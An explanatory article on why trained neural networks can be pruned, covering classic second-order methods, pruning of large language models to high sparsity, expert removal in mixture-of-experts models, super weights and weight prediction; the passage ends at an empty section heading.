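# Why trained neural networks can be pruned, and what that says about how they work

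## What pruning removes and the three explanations of why it works

Pruning means deleting parts of a trained neural network, usually so that it takes less memory and computation to run. Researchers have done it since the late 1980s. They can often delete 90% or more of a network's adjustable numbers without hurting its performance on the task it learned, as Jonathan Frankle recounts in the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Do Neural Networks Really Need to Be So Big?* (2021). *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026) describes why this is possible as a fundamental question behind every pruning method, and it remains open.

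### Weights, units and training loss

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers of units, also called neurons. A unit takes the outputs from the previous layer, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. A weight therefore sets how much one unit's output counts in another unit's total, and a weight of zero has the same effect as no connection.

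The weights start at random values, and training adjusts them. A loss function combines the network's errors on the training examples into a single number, the training loss, which is lower when the predictions are better. The training procedure computes a gradient for every weight, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. It then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats both steps many thousands of times. The networks in the early pruning experiments had a few thousand weights, while GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion.

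Pruning a weight means setting it to zero and keeping it there. Sparsity is the fraction of weights that are zero, so a network at 90% sparsity keeps one weight in ten. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights, while structured pruning removes whole units, layers or other coherent blocks. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021), a survey of more than 300 papers, explains that scattered zeros add overhead because the computer must keep track of where the remaining weights are, whereas removing a whole unit leaves a smaller ordinary network. However, structured pruning offers a coarser choice of what to remove.

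*From LLMs to LRMs* (2026) defines two more terms that recur in work on language models. Calibration uses a small sample of text, called the calibration data, to estimate which parts of the network matter. Recovery training trains the pruned network further, so that the remaining weights adjust and restore lost performance.

Hoefler and colleagues describe how accuracy on new examples typically changes as sparsity rises. It may improve slightly at first, then it stays nearly level over a long range, which is the part that needs explaining, and finally it falls steeply.

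### What it costs to delete one weight

The surest way to learn what a weight contributes is to delete it, measure the loss again and put it back. Nobody can afford this for every weight of a large network, let alone for every combination of weights. In 1989 Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, replaced the measurement with a prediction. They approximated the loss near the trained weights by a second-order Taylor expansion. If each weight $w_i$ changes by $\delta w_i$, the loss $E$ changes by roughly

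$$\delta E \approx \sum_i g_i\,\delta w_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta w_i^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} h_{ij}\,\delta w_i\,\delta w_j$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient for weight $i$. The curvature $h_{ii}$ is the rate at which that gradient changes as weight $i$ changes, and $h_{ij}$ is the rate at which it changes as a different weight $j$ changes. Together the $h$ values form the Hessian matrix.

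The approximation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, where the slope for every weight is zero, so the gradient term drops out. If a slope were not zero, a small change to that weight in one direction would lower the loss further. Real training stops near a minimum but rarely exactly at one, so later researchers have put the gradient term back. The curvatures at a minimum also cannot be negative, so under this approximation deleting a weight either raises the training loss or leaves it unchanged.

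Le Cun and colleagues dropped the last sum too. For their network of about 2,600 weights the Hessian has some 6.5 million entries, too many to compute comfortably at the time, so they assumed that the cost of deleting several weights is the sum of the individual costs. Deleting a weight means changing it by $-w_i$, which leaves

$$s_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,h_{ii}\,w_i^2$$

The saliency of a weight is half its curvature times the square of the weight. Computing all the curvatures takes about as much work as computing the gradients. A weight has high curvature when it carries a strong signal and the loss reacts sharply to changes in the receiving unit's total input.

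Deleting a weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 50 increases the loss by ½ × 50 × 0.1² = 0.25. Deleting a weight of 2.0 with a curvature of 0.02 increases it by only ½ × 0.02 × 2.0² = 0.04. Magnitude pruning, a simpler method that deletes the weights closest to zero, would remove the small weight and keep the large one, although deleting the small one increases the loss about six times as much. Ranking by magnitude agrees with ranking by saliency when all the curvatures are equal, but there is little reason to expect them to be.

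The 1989 experiment used a network that read handwritten digits from postal codes. Deleting weights in order of saliency raised the loss much less than deleting them in order of magnitude, and random deletion raised it so much that its curve did not fit on the same plot. The predicted loss matched the actual loss until about 800 weights, or 30%, were gone. Past that point, the cross terms that the prediction neglected began to affect the loss noticeably. With retraining, Le Cun and colleagues could delete 60% of the weights with almost no change on either the training or the test examples.

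They also removed an entire layer from an earlier, larger version of the network. It then misclassified fewer test digits, even though its squared error rose tenfold on the training data and by half on the test data, so a claim that pruning did no harm applies only to the measure used.

The formula is still in use. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses it to prune large language models, estimating the curvatures from squared gradients that the training software already keeps.

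### Adjusting the weights that remain

Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, published in 1992, objected to the neglect of the cross terms. In every problem they had examined, those terms were comparable in size to the ones Le Cun and colleagues kept. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the full Hessian $H$. For each weight $w_q$ it works out the least damaging way to bring that weight to zero while all the other weights move to compensate. The resulting cost is

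$$L_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}$$

and the same calculation gives the new values of the surviving weights. If the cross terms really are zero, the expression reduces to the 1989 saliency.

Optimal Brain Surgeon was demonstrated on a nine-weight network trained on the exclusive-or problem, in which the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each picked a different weight to delete. The network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon still solved the problem without retraining, while the other two could not solve it even after retraining. On three small benchmark tasks, Optimal Brain Surgeon cut networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 with the same accuracy.

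The drawback of both methods is the amount of computation they require. In *Data-free parameter pruning for Deep Neural Networks*, Srinivas and Babu (2015) tried them on a network with one hidden layer of 20 units. Optimal Brain Damage took seven minutes and Optimal Brain Surgeon took more than five hours. Applying either method to modern networks requires further approximations of the Hessian.

### Train, prune and retrain

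Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) revived interest in pruning with *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, which went back to removing weights by magnitude alone. They trained an image-recognition network as usual, deleted every weight whose magnitude was below a threshold, retrained the remaining weights from their existing values, and repeated the cycle. This cut AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million and VGG-16 from 138 million to 10.3 million, with no loss of accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

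Much of the thirteenfold saving came from VGG-16's three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit of the layer before. These layers held about 90% of the network's weights, and Han and colleagues cut the two largest to about 4% of their original weights. The network's first layer, which works directly on the pixels, kept 58%. Other designers had already begun to replace fully connected layers with alternatives that used fewer weights, so these figures reflect the network designs of the time.

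Retraining let Han and colleagues prune many more of AlexNet's weights. Without it, they could delete about half before accuracy suffered. One round of pruning and retraining let them reduce the number of weights by a factor of five, and repeated rounds by a factor of nine. The retraining took 173 hours, compared with 75 hours for training the original network.

Retraining also helps explain why magnitude works well despite being a crude criterion. Hoefler and colleagues give an example in which a ResNet-50 image network loses far more accuracy right after magnitude-based deletion than after deletion guided by second-order information. Retraining closes most of the gap, and at 95% sparsity the final difference is 0.4 percentage points. This makes it harder to infer how the original network worked, because good performance after long retraining shows that a sparse network can do the task,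 but not whether the deleted weights were doing anything before pruning.

### Idle and duplicated components

Removing a component may do little harm because it is idle, contributing almost nothing to the output on the data tested, or because it is duplicated, making a contribution that other parts also supply or could supply. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix et al., 2019) makes a similar distinction between "prunable" and "redundant" units, and proves with small constructions that either property can occur without the other.

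A simplified version of their constructions has two units, A and B, that carry the same signal $u$ to a single output. In every row of the table, the intact network outputs exactly $u$.

| Output weights of A and B | Output after deleting B | Change to A that restores the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | $u$ | none needed |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | $0.5u$ | raise its weight to 1 |
| 5.5 and −4.5 | $5.5u$ | lower its weight to 1 |

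With weights of 1 and 0, B contributes nothing, so deleting it doesn't change the output. With 0.5 and 0.5, deleting either unit halves the output unless the other unit's weight is doubled. In the last row, B is just as much a duplicate, but removing it without adjusting A's weight makes the output badly wrong. A duplicate unit that contributes to the output can be replaced, but only by changing the remaining unit's weight to compensate.

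The two second-order methods treat the middle row differently. Suppose the correct output is $u$, the loss is half the squared error, and $u^2$ averages 1. Every entry of the Hessian is then 1. Optimal Brain Damage gives each weight a saliency of ½ × 1 × 0.5² = 0.125, which is exactly the loss after deleting one unit and leaving the other unchanged. Deleting both gives a loss of 0.5, twice the sum of the saliencies, because Optimal Brain Damage neglects the cross terms. Optimal Brain Surgeon raises the remaining unit's weight to 1, so the loss it predicts from deleting one unit is almost zero. (The matrix first needs a small constant on its diagonal to be invertible, which Hassibi and Stork add anyway.) *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) describes this update as shifting a deleted weight's contribution onto remaining inputs that correlate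 with it.

Real networks contain near-duplicate units that can be merged. Srinivas and Babu looked for pairs of units with similar incoming weights, deleted one of each pair and added its output weight to the other's. In a digit-reading network, they removed 420 of the 500 units in the largest layer this way, and accuracy fell from 99.06% to 98.35%. When they skipped the addition step in their 20-unit test network, the method failed completely. Their score for choosing pairs multiplies the difference between two units by the squared output weight of the one to be deleted, so it also selects units that simply have little effect on the output, and the 420 probably included both kinds.

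Whether a weight is idle depends on the data. In one of the digit networks that Han and colleagues pruned, the surviving first-layer weights came mostly from pixels near the centre of the image, because people had written the digits there. The weights from the margins were of little use for those images, though they might have mattered for others.

Training conditions affect which kind of surplus appears. Casper and colleagues varied the random starting weights of otherwise identical AlexNets and found a trade-off in which some settings produced more prunable units and others produced more redundant ones.

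### Three explanations

According to the spare-capacity explanation, pruning works because the network is larger than its task requires. Nobody can calculate in advance how many weights a task needs, so designers tend to use too many, and the surplus weights end up idle or duplicated. In support, Hoefler and colleagues cite a finding that 95% of a network's weights can sometimes be predicted from the remaining 5%. On this view, a larger network trained for the same task should tolerate higher sparsity, and the same network should tolerate less sparsity if the task is harder or there is more training data.

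According to the training explanation, pruning works because of how networks are trained. Either the extra weights help training find a good solution, or the training setup leaves parts of the network unused. In the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab article, Frankle compares this to calculus, which takes far more work to learn than to remember. If this explanation is right, a small network trained from fresh random weights should do worse than a pruned network of the same size, and changing the training recipe should change how much can be pruned, even if the architecture and data stay the same. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), by Frankle and Michael Carbin, is the best-known complication. It reports "winning tickets", sparse subnetworks that match the full network when trained alone from their original starting weights.

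According to the overlapping-mechanisms explanation, several mechanisms in the network do the same job, so pruning can remove some and leave others to do it. These mechanisms may be heuristics, rules that give good answers on some inputs but not others, rather than copies of one another. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) is about such rules. A hypothetical model might have one rule that favours the larger number and another that favours the larger unit. Both rules favour 5 kilometres over 3 metres, so the model could lose either one and still give that answer. Only the number rule helps it compare 5 kilometres with 3 kilometres.

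If mechanisms overlap in this way, deleting several components that compensate for one another should harm performance more than the separate deletions added together. Backups should also be hard to identify by ablating (switching off) one component at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports such a case in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Three attention heads, components that move information between words, are mainly responsible for choosing which of two names completes a sentence, and eight others are known backups. Ranking heads by the effect of switching each one off placed a backup above a non-backup 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. Comparing each head's effect before and after removing the main three raised this to 94%.

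There is some doubt about what these backups are. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the apparent repair comes from heads that already oppose each other in the intact model. Removing two exact copies together would also do more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each separately, as it did for the pair with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, so that result alone cannot establish that a network uses several different rules.

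All three explanations can be true of the same network. *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning* (2026) combines two of them, describing networks as having far more weights than their task requires and adding that this redundancy can aid optimization. The extra weights could also hold overlapping rules. How much each explanation accounts for in a given network is still unsettled, and testing pruned networks on unusual inputs is one way to find out. If the deleted weights were truly surplus, a pruned network should handle rare cases about as well as common ones. If they carried one of several partial rules, the network should fail on rare cases first, while its average accuracy still looks normal.

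## How much of a large language model can be removed

Large language models are hard to prune by training, pruning and retraining, because few researchers can afford to retrain billions of weights. Magnitude pruning without retraining also fails on them. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) tried it on OPT-175B, Meta's model with 175 billion weights. Performance held up with about 10% of the weights removed and collapsed completely beyond 30%. Later methods can remove far more, but how much depends on how much damage is acceptable and how it is measured.

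The usual measure is perplexity. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and its loss is high when it gave the actual next token a low probability. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 predicts as well, on average, as one that narrows each choice to ten equally likely tokens. The perplexities below are for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, unless noted otherwise.

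### Pruning one layer at a time

SparseGPT applies Optimal Brain Surgeon to each layer separately. It ignores the loss of the whole network and tries only to keep the layer's own output the same. Let $W$ be the layer's weight matrix, $X$ its inputs on the calibration data, $M$ a mask with a 1 for every surviving weight and a 0 for every deleted one, and $\hat{W}$ the adjusted weights. The goal is to minimize

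$$\lVert WX - (M \odot \hat{W})X \rVert^2$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. This error is exactly quadratic in the weights, so Hassibi and Stork's formula, which is only an approximation for a whole network, is exact here. The Hessian is $XX^\top$, which depends only on the layer's inputs and requires no gradients. Each row of $W$ holds the incoming weights of one unit, and all the units receive the same inputs, so all the rows start with the same Hessian.

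The difficulty comes once different rows lose different weights. Only surviving weights can compensate for a deletion, so each row then needs its own matrix inverse, and a layer may have thousands of rows. Frantar and Alistarh avoid this by going through the columns in a fixed order:

1. Run the calibration data through the network and record the layer's inputs. They used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from C4, a collection of web pages.
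2. Take the first 128 columns of the weight matrix, score every weight in them by its Optimal Brain Surgeon cost, and mark the cheapest half for deletion (if the target is 50% sparsity).
3. Go through these columns from left to right. Set each marked weight to zero and adjust the weights to its right in the same row to cancel as much of the error as possible. Weights to the left stay as they are.
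4. Score the next 128 columns using their adjusted values, and continue to the end of the matrix. Then move on to the next layer.

At each step, every row has the same columns available for adjustment, so all rows can use the same sequence of inverses. However, this leaves fewer weights to compensate for each deletion. Pruning OPT-175B this way took about four hours on a single GPU, the type of chip these models run on.

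Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, dropped the compensation step altogether. Their method, Wanda, gives the weight from input $j$ to unit $i$ the score

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

The second factor is the size of input $j$ across the calibration data, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared values. Within each unit, Wanda deletes the weights with the lowest scores and leaves the rest unchanged.

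Suppose we must remove one weight from a unit that computes $y = 0.2x_1 + 1.0x_2$. On the calibration data, $x_1$ is typically around 100 and $x_2$ around 1. Magnitude pruning removes the 0.2 weight because it is smaller, which changes the output by about 20. Wanda scores the 0.2 weight about 20 times higher than the 1.0 weight, so it removes the 1.0 weight and changes the output by only about 1.

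Inputs this unequal occur in large language models. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, in models with more than roughly 6 billion weights, a few internal signals are about 100 times larger than the rest, and that setting them to zero seriously damages the model. Magnitude pruning does not take these signals into account.

Wanda is also closely related to Optimal Brain Damage. If the loss is half the squared error in the layer's output, the curvature for a weight is $\lVert X_j \rVert_2^2$ and its saliency is $\tfrac{1}{2}W_{ij}^2\lVert X_j \rVert_2^2$. This is half the square of the Wanda score, so the two measures rank weights identically. Computing Wanda's scores for LLaMA-7B, another Meta model, took half a second, compared with 203 seconds for SparseGPT.

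### The supposed limit at 50 to 60%

Pruning OPT-175B to 50% sparsity with SparseGPT lowered its perplexity from 8.35 to 8.21, a slight improvement that Frantar and Alistarh think is specific to the dataset. Its average accuracy on five question-answering and text-completion tasks rose from 70.29% to 70.52%. They also reported little loss at 60% sparsity, which meant discarding more than 100 billion weights. Pruning harmed smaller models more. At 50% sparsity, for example, the perplexity of the 2.7-billion-weight version of OPT rose from 12.47 to 13.48.

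Wanda did about as well as SparseGPT without adjusting any weights. At 50% sparsity, it raised LLaMA-7B's perplexity from 5.68 to 7.26, compared with 7.22 for SparseGPT and 17.29 for magnitude pruning. Average accuracy on seven tasks still fell from 59.99% to 54.21%. At 70% sparsity, Wanda's perplexity was 84.50. Adding weight updates reduced this to 29.65, still more than five times that of the unpruned model.

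Further methods brought only modest gains at high sparsity. *The Unseen Frontier* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025) describes a general belief in a "sparsity wall" at around 50 to 60%. By contrast, researchers had often pruned older and smaller networks to 90% or more, although usually with retraining. One common explanation for the wall was that small errors in each layer feed into the next and grow.

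### Optimizing the whole network

Lee and colleagues argued that the limit on pruning came from working layer by layer. Besides letting errors grow, this approach fixes the early layers before the later ones have changed, so it can't revise a bad choice. It also makes every layer reproduce the original layer's output, although a good sparse network might work with different intermediate outputs. Even matching those outputs perfectly on the calibration data doesn't guarantee that the model will predict text well.

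Their method, ELSA, minimizes the language-modelling loss $f$ of the whole network under the constraint that at most $k$ weights are nonzero. Ordinary training cannot enforce such a constraint, because gradients only say how to change each weight slightly and not which weights to eliminate. ELSA therefore uses the alternating direction method of multipliers, an established optimization technique that splits the problem in two. It keeps one copy of the weights, $x$, for training and a second copy, $z$, that is always sparse. A third set of numbers, $u$, accumulates the differences between the copies. ELSA repeats three updates:

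1. Train $x$ to lower $f(x) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert x - z + u \rVert^2$. The first term rewards good predictions. The second pulls $x$ towards $z - u$, with a strength set by $\lambda$.
2. Replace $z$ with a sparse version of $x + u$. The standard technique keeps the $k$ largest entries. ELSA first multiplies the square of each entry by an estimate of that weight's curvature, so it ranks weights much as Optimal Brain Damage does.
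3. Add $x - z$ to $u$.

To see what $u$ does, suppose a weight is 0.3 in $x$ but 0 in $z$, and $u$ starts at 0. The third update raises $u$ to 0.3, so the next round of training pulls the weight more strongly, towards −0.3 instead of 0. The weight shrinks if the network doesn't need it. If the prediction loss holds it at 0.3, $u$ keeps growing, and the value used in the second update rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and then 0.9. Eventually the weight may displace another one in the sparse copy. Unlike SparseGPT and Wanda, ELSA can therefore reverse a deletion during training.

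ELSA also uses far more data than the earlier methods. Lee and colleagues trained it on 32,768 passages (about 67 million tokens), compared with 128 for SparseGPT and Wanda. Before pruning, LLaMA-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 and an average accuracy of 59.67% on seven tasks. Their results for pruning it were as follows.

| Sparsity | Wanda perplexity | SparseGPT perplexity | ELSA perplexity | ELSA accuracy |
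|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.92 | 7.01 | 7.50 | 56.39% |
| 60% | 10.79 | 10.20 | 9.16 | 51.41% |
| 70% | 76.32 | 27.12 | 13.20 | 46.21% |
| 80% | 4,096 | 107.3 | 20.83 | 40.43% |
| 90% | about 20,000 | 1,430 | 26.97 | 38.52% |

ELSA is slightly worse than the simpler methods at 50% sparsity, but it does not collapse at higher sparsity. Part of its advantage comes from more training data. When Lee and colleagues pruned with Wanda to 90% and then retrained all the surviving weights on as much data as ELSA used, perplexity fell to 42.40, still well above ELSA's 26.97. The gap was wider at 95%, where ELSA reached 38.91 and retrained Wanda 84.30, and wider still at 99%, where the figures were 55.94 and 146.37.

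### What 90% sparsity costs

Lee and colleagues describe the 90% model as retaining "high model fidelity". That is fair compared with models that had collapsed, but the 90% model is much worse than the unpruned one. Perplexity rises almost fivefold, from 5.47 to 26.97, which means that the typical probability (the geometric mean) the model assigns to the correct next token falls from about 18% to under 4%. On C4, perplexity rises from 7.26 to 23.14.

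Guessing would give an average accuracy of about 36% on the seven tasks, since three offer two possible answers and the other four mostly offer four. The 90% sparse model scores 38.52%, so it has lost nearly all of the original model's advantage over guessing. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it scores 52.71%, exactly the same as several of the collapsed models, probably because all these models give the same answer to every question.

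*Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2026) improved on ELSA with a method called ETAPS. It freezes the original weights and deletes some of them in each of up to 32 stages. After each stage, it trains a small set of corrections to the surviving weights, using the language-modelling loss. It also uses the gradients from this training to choose the next deletions, scoring each weight by its magnitude times the average size of its gradient. This score roughly estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero.

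The schedule deletes quickly at first and then slows down. With a target of 90% sparsity, it reaches 79% at the sixteenth stage, before a quarter of the training steps have passed, leaving most of the training for the last and hardest deletions. Deleting everything in one step and then training the same number of corrections gave a perplexity of 34.17, compared with 20.98 for gradual deletion. At 50% sparsity, the two methods gave almost the same result.

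ETAPS had lower perplexity than ELSA on all six models, at every sparsity tested from 50 to 90%. For LLaMA-2-7B at 90%, Randrianantenaina and colleagues measured 20.98 for ETAPS and 27.98 for their own run of ELSA. They also measured 31.27 for Wanda with full retraining, compared with the 42.40 Lee and colleagues reported, so ELSA's lead over this simpler approach may be much smaller than it appeared. All of these results come from single runs.

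Even with ETAPS, perplexity at 90% sparsity is nearly four times that of the unpruned model. Average accuracy is 38.84%, compared with 38.41% for ELSA in the same comparison, so ETAPS's lower perplexity brought almost no benefit on these tasks. Larger models do better but still lose a great deal. At 90% sparsity, LLaMA-2-70B's perplexity rises from 3.32 to 11.69. That is about twice the perplexity of the unpruned LLaMA-2-7B, which has a similar number of nonzero weights.

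If little loss means staying within a few percentage points of the original accuracy, the limit for LLaMA-2-7B remains close to 50% sparsity. ELSA loses about 3 points at 50% and 8 at 60%, while ETAPS loses 11 at 70%. With ELSA, performance declines steadily beyond 60% instead of collapsing, which had been thought unavoidable. Any claim about how far a model can be pruned should therefore include how much worse the pruned model is than the original.

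### Finding a sparse network or building one

Methods that retrain the weights might reveal redundancy that was already in the network, or they might build a new sparse network from what is left of it. Which of these they do is a further question for the three explanations of pruning.

Wanda is the clearest case of redundancy that exists before pruning. Every weight it keeps has its original value, so the full network already contained the sparse one. Sun and colleagues conclude that language models contain effective sparse subnetworks that are "exact", while Frantar and Alistarh locate theirs in the "close neighborhood" of the original. The difference hardly matters at 50% sparsity, where adding weight updates to Wanda left LLaMA-7B's perplexity essentially unchanged (7.32 with updates, 7.26 without). At 70%, the same kind of update cut perplexity by almost two-thirds. The surviving weights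 then have to compensate for the deleted ones, just as the remaining unit did in the pair with output weights of 0.5 and 0.5.

The best evidence at 90% sparsity comes from varying how many weights ETAPS may correct through training. When it gradually deleted weights from LLaMA-2-7B without correcting any, the model barely worked, with a perplexity of 463. Allowing at most 20 million corrections brought perplexity down to 20.70. About 650 million weights survive at this sparsity, so at least 97% of them kept their original values.

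This training probably did not teach the network language from scratch, since it used 67 million tokens, whereas Meta trained LLaMA-2 on about 2 trillion. The choice of surviving weights also matters. Randrianantenaina and colleagues gave the same recovery training to models that Wanda and SparseGPT had pruned to 90% sparsity, using a method that can also swap which weights survive. Perplexity ended at 38.71 for the Wanda version and 30.67 for the SparseGPT version, so the training did not erase the difference between the two pruned models.

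Lee and colleagues, however, pruned a small model, OPT-125M, using between 256 and about 32,000 passages of data. More data soon stopped helping when the method imitated the original layers, but kept helping when it optimized the language-modelling loss. This continued improvement looks more like learning than like locating something that was already there, although more data would also help a method choose the right weights. Training a randomly chosen set of surviving weights in the same way would help distinguish between these explanations.

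The 50% results from Wanda are therefore better evidence about the original network than the 90% results from ELSA and ETAPS. The 90% results show that a little training can produce a moderately capable sparse network, which is compatible with all three explanations.

### Removing whole experts

Researchers also remove larger parts of language models, including entire layers and, in mixture-of-experts models, entire experts. Many layers of a mixture-of-experts model contain separate subnetworks, called experts. For each token, a router selects a few experts and gives each one a weight, called a gate value, and the layer adds up their outputs using these weights. Qwen3-Coder-480B, for example, has 160 experts in each such layer and uses eight of them per token. Training usually includes a penalty intended to spread the work evenly, but *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts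 language models* (2026) notes that use remains very uneven and that this makes expert pruning possible.

The simplest approach is to delete the experts that the router selects least often. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, argue that this can discard specialists that matter a great deal when their turn comes. Their method, REAP, scores expert $j$ by

$$S_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} g_j(x)\,\lVert f_j(x) \rVert_2$$

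where $X_j$ is the set of calibration tokens sent to the expert, $g_j(x)$ is its gate value and $f_j(x)$ is its output. The score is the expert's average contribution on the tokens where the router uses it, however rare those are. REAP deletes the experts with the lowest scores in each layer, and the router then chooses among the rest. There is no recovery training.

Removing half the experts from Qwen3-Coder-480B with the pruning method REAP lowered its average coding score from 63.6% to 61.9%. For Kimi-K2, which has a trillion weights, the score fell from 63.1% to 62.4%. Deleting the least-used half of the experts cut the Qwen model's score to 1%. Other scores fell more with REAP. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions dropped from 75.0% to 69.2% for the Qwen model and from 78.0% to 64.3% for Kimi-K2. On the smaller models that Lasby and colleagues tested, removing half the experts lowered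 scores by about 7% on coding and 13% on multiple-choice questions.

These results depend heavily on the calibration data. The coding scores come from models calibrated on code and related material. When Lasby and colleagues calibrated on general web text from C4 instead, coding accuracy collapsed, and several of the pruned models produced no coherent output. With that calibration, REAP had evidently removed experts that were essential for programming. An expert can be nearly unused in one domain and essential in another, like the margin weights in the digit-reading network, so the claim that half the experts are unnecessary is true only for a particular kind of work.

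The kind of calibration text seems to matter more than the amount. *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (2026) proposes two newer scoring methods and finds that 32 calibration samples give stable results when removing a quarter or half of the experts, with no consistent gain from 64 or 128.

Experiments on merging help to show whether the surplus experts are idle or duplicated. If two experts did the same thing, combining them into one should cost almost nothing. Lasby and colleagues derive an approximate error for replacing experts $i$ and $j$ with a fixed average of the two:

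$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g_i + g_j)^2\big]\cdot \mathrm{Var}[r]\cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert f_i - f_j \rVert^2\big]$$

Here $r$ is expert $i$'s share of the pair's combined gate value. The error is zero if the experts are identical or if the router always mixes them in the same proportion. Merging did badly on tasks that require writing. When the number of experts in Qwen3-30B was halved, the two merging methods scored 36.4% and 39.7% on coding, compared with 54.1% for REAP and 55.8% for the intact model. The experts that these methods grouped together also had very different weights, even after one method reordered their units to match as closely as possible.

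This suggests that most of the removable experts are not copies of one another. The evidence is not conclusive, because real merging methods average the experts' weights rather than their outputs, which can fail even when two experts compute similar things. Merging also scored slightly higher than REAP on multiple-choice questions, 54.2% against 50.3% for the same model. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) compares REAP with a newer merging method that avoids adding the gate values, and still favours pruning.

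REAP cannot answer the question by itself because it scores each expert separately. If two experts did the same job and both contributed strongly, both would receive high scores, and REAP would keep them without detecting the duplication. *Higher-order pruning* makes the same criticism of all the standard methods.

### Single weights that a model cannot lose

Deleting a single weight can ruin a large language model if it is one of what Yu and colleagues, who reported the effect in 2024, called super weights. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test on five models by zeroing the super weights that Yu and colleagues had identified in them. Perplexity rose enormously in all five. In OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, it rose from 9.59 to 42,024.

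The damage to OLMo-7B was much less obvious on multiple-choice questions, where its accuracy fell from 73.3% to 60.5%. Choosing the most probable of four answers is far easier than producing text, so a model that can no longer write can still keep much of its score on such a test. The smaller OLMo-1B dropped to 27.0%, close to the roughly 25% that guessing would score.

Super weights are linked to the unusually large signals that cause problems for magnitude pruning. Yu and colleagues traced those signals to individual weights, mostly in the output matrices of a layer's feedforward part, where the model processes each token separately. Subramanian and colleagues found nine positions in OLMo-1B that produced the largest spikes on each of 1,000 text samples. These weights therefore matter for almost any input, unlike experts that matter only for code.

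Magnitude alone is not enough to identify super weights. Subramanian and colleagues deleted the largest-magnitude weights in five other models and saw no measurable effect. They conclude that not every model has super weights, but their test cannot establish this, because the super weights in those models may be smaller ones.

A model with super weights can still work after half of its weights are deleted, but its redundancy is not spread evenly. No other weights compensate for the loss of a super weight, even though the model may contain billions of weights that can be removed.

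Super weights are also poor targets for further training. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 largest weights in OLMo-1B on a set of science questions, and accuracy fell from 60.65% to 26.30%, about the level of guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same type of matrix raised accuracy to 64.18%. So a weight's importance to the finished network is a poor guide to whether adjusting it will help. This matters for methods such as ETAPS that repair a pruned model by changing only a small share of its weights.

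## The view that trained networks have spare capacity

The spare-capacity explanation needs evidence beyond pruning results, because those are what it has to explain. Better evidence comes from examining the weights and units of trained networks, and from working out how short a description of a network can be.

### Predicting most of the weights from a few

In a network that processes images, each unit in the first layer has a weight for each pixel it receives. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar weights, because these units tend to respond to edges and smooth patches. In *Predicting Parameters in Deep Learning*, Denil, Shakibi and colleagues (2013) reasoned from this that a few of the weights should be enough to estimate the others.

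They made the estimates with kernel ridge regression:

$$\mathbf{w} = \mathbf{k}_\alpha^\top(\mathbf{K}_\alpha + c\,\mathbf{I})^{-1}\,\mathbf{w}_\alpha$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_\alpha$ contains the weights at a randomly chosen set of pixels, and $\mathbf{w}$ contains the estimated weights for every pixel in the patch. $\mathbf{K}_\alpha$ holds the similarity between each pair of chosen pixels, and $\mathbf{k}_\alpha$ holds the similarity between each chosen pixel and every pixel in the patch. The constant $c$ keeps the estimates stable. Similarity falls with the distance between pixels. The inputs to deeper layers often have no position, so for those layers Denil and colleagues based similarity on how strongly the input units' activity varied together.

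Everything that multiplies $\mathbf{w}_\alpha$ can stay fixed during training, so Denil and colleagues could train only the chosen weights and compute the rest with the formula. In the best case, they could compute more than 95% of the weights this way with no loss of accuracy. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they had to train 25% of the weights to keep nearly all the accuracy.

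The predicted weights are not zero and the network uses them, so this is evidence that weights are duplicated, not that they are unused. The formula also uses outside knowledge, such as the smoothness of images. *Sharp Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Affine Latent Parameterizations* (2026) points out that the predictors depend on the task and come with no guarantee for other functions. When Denil and colleagues also trained the multiplying matrix, the network did worse than one whose weights were all trained in the usual way. A few adjustable weights were enough only when the researchers had chosen the rest well, which also gives some support to the training explanation.

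### Surplus units in wider networks

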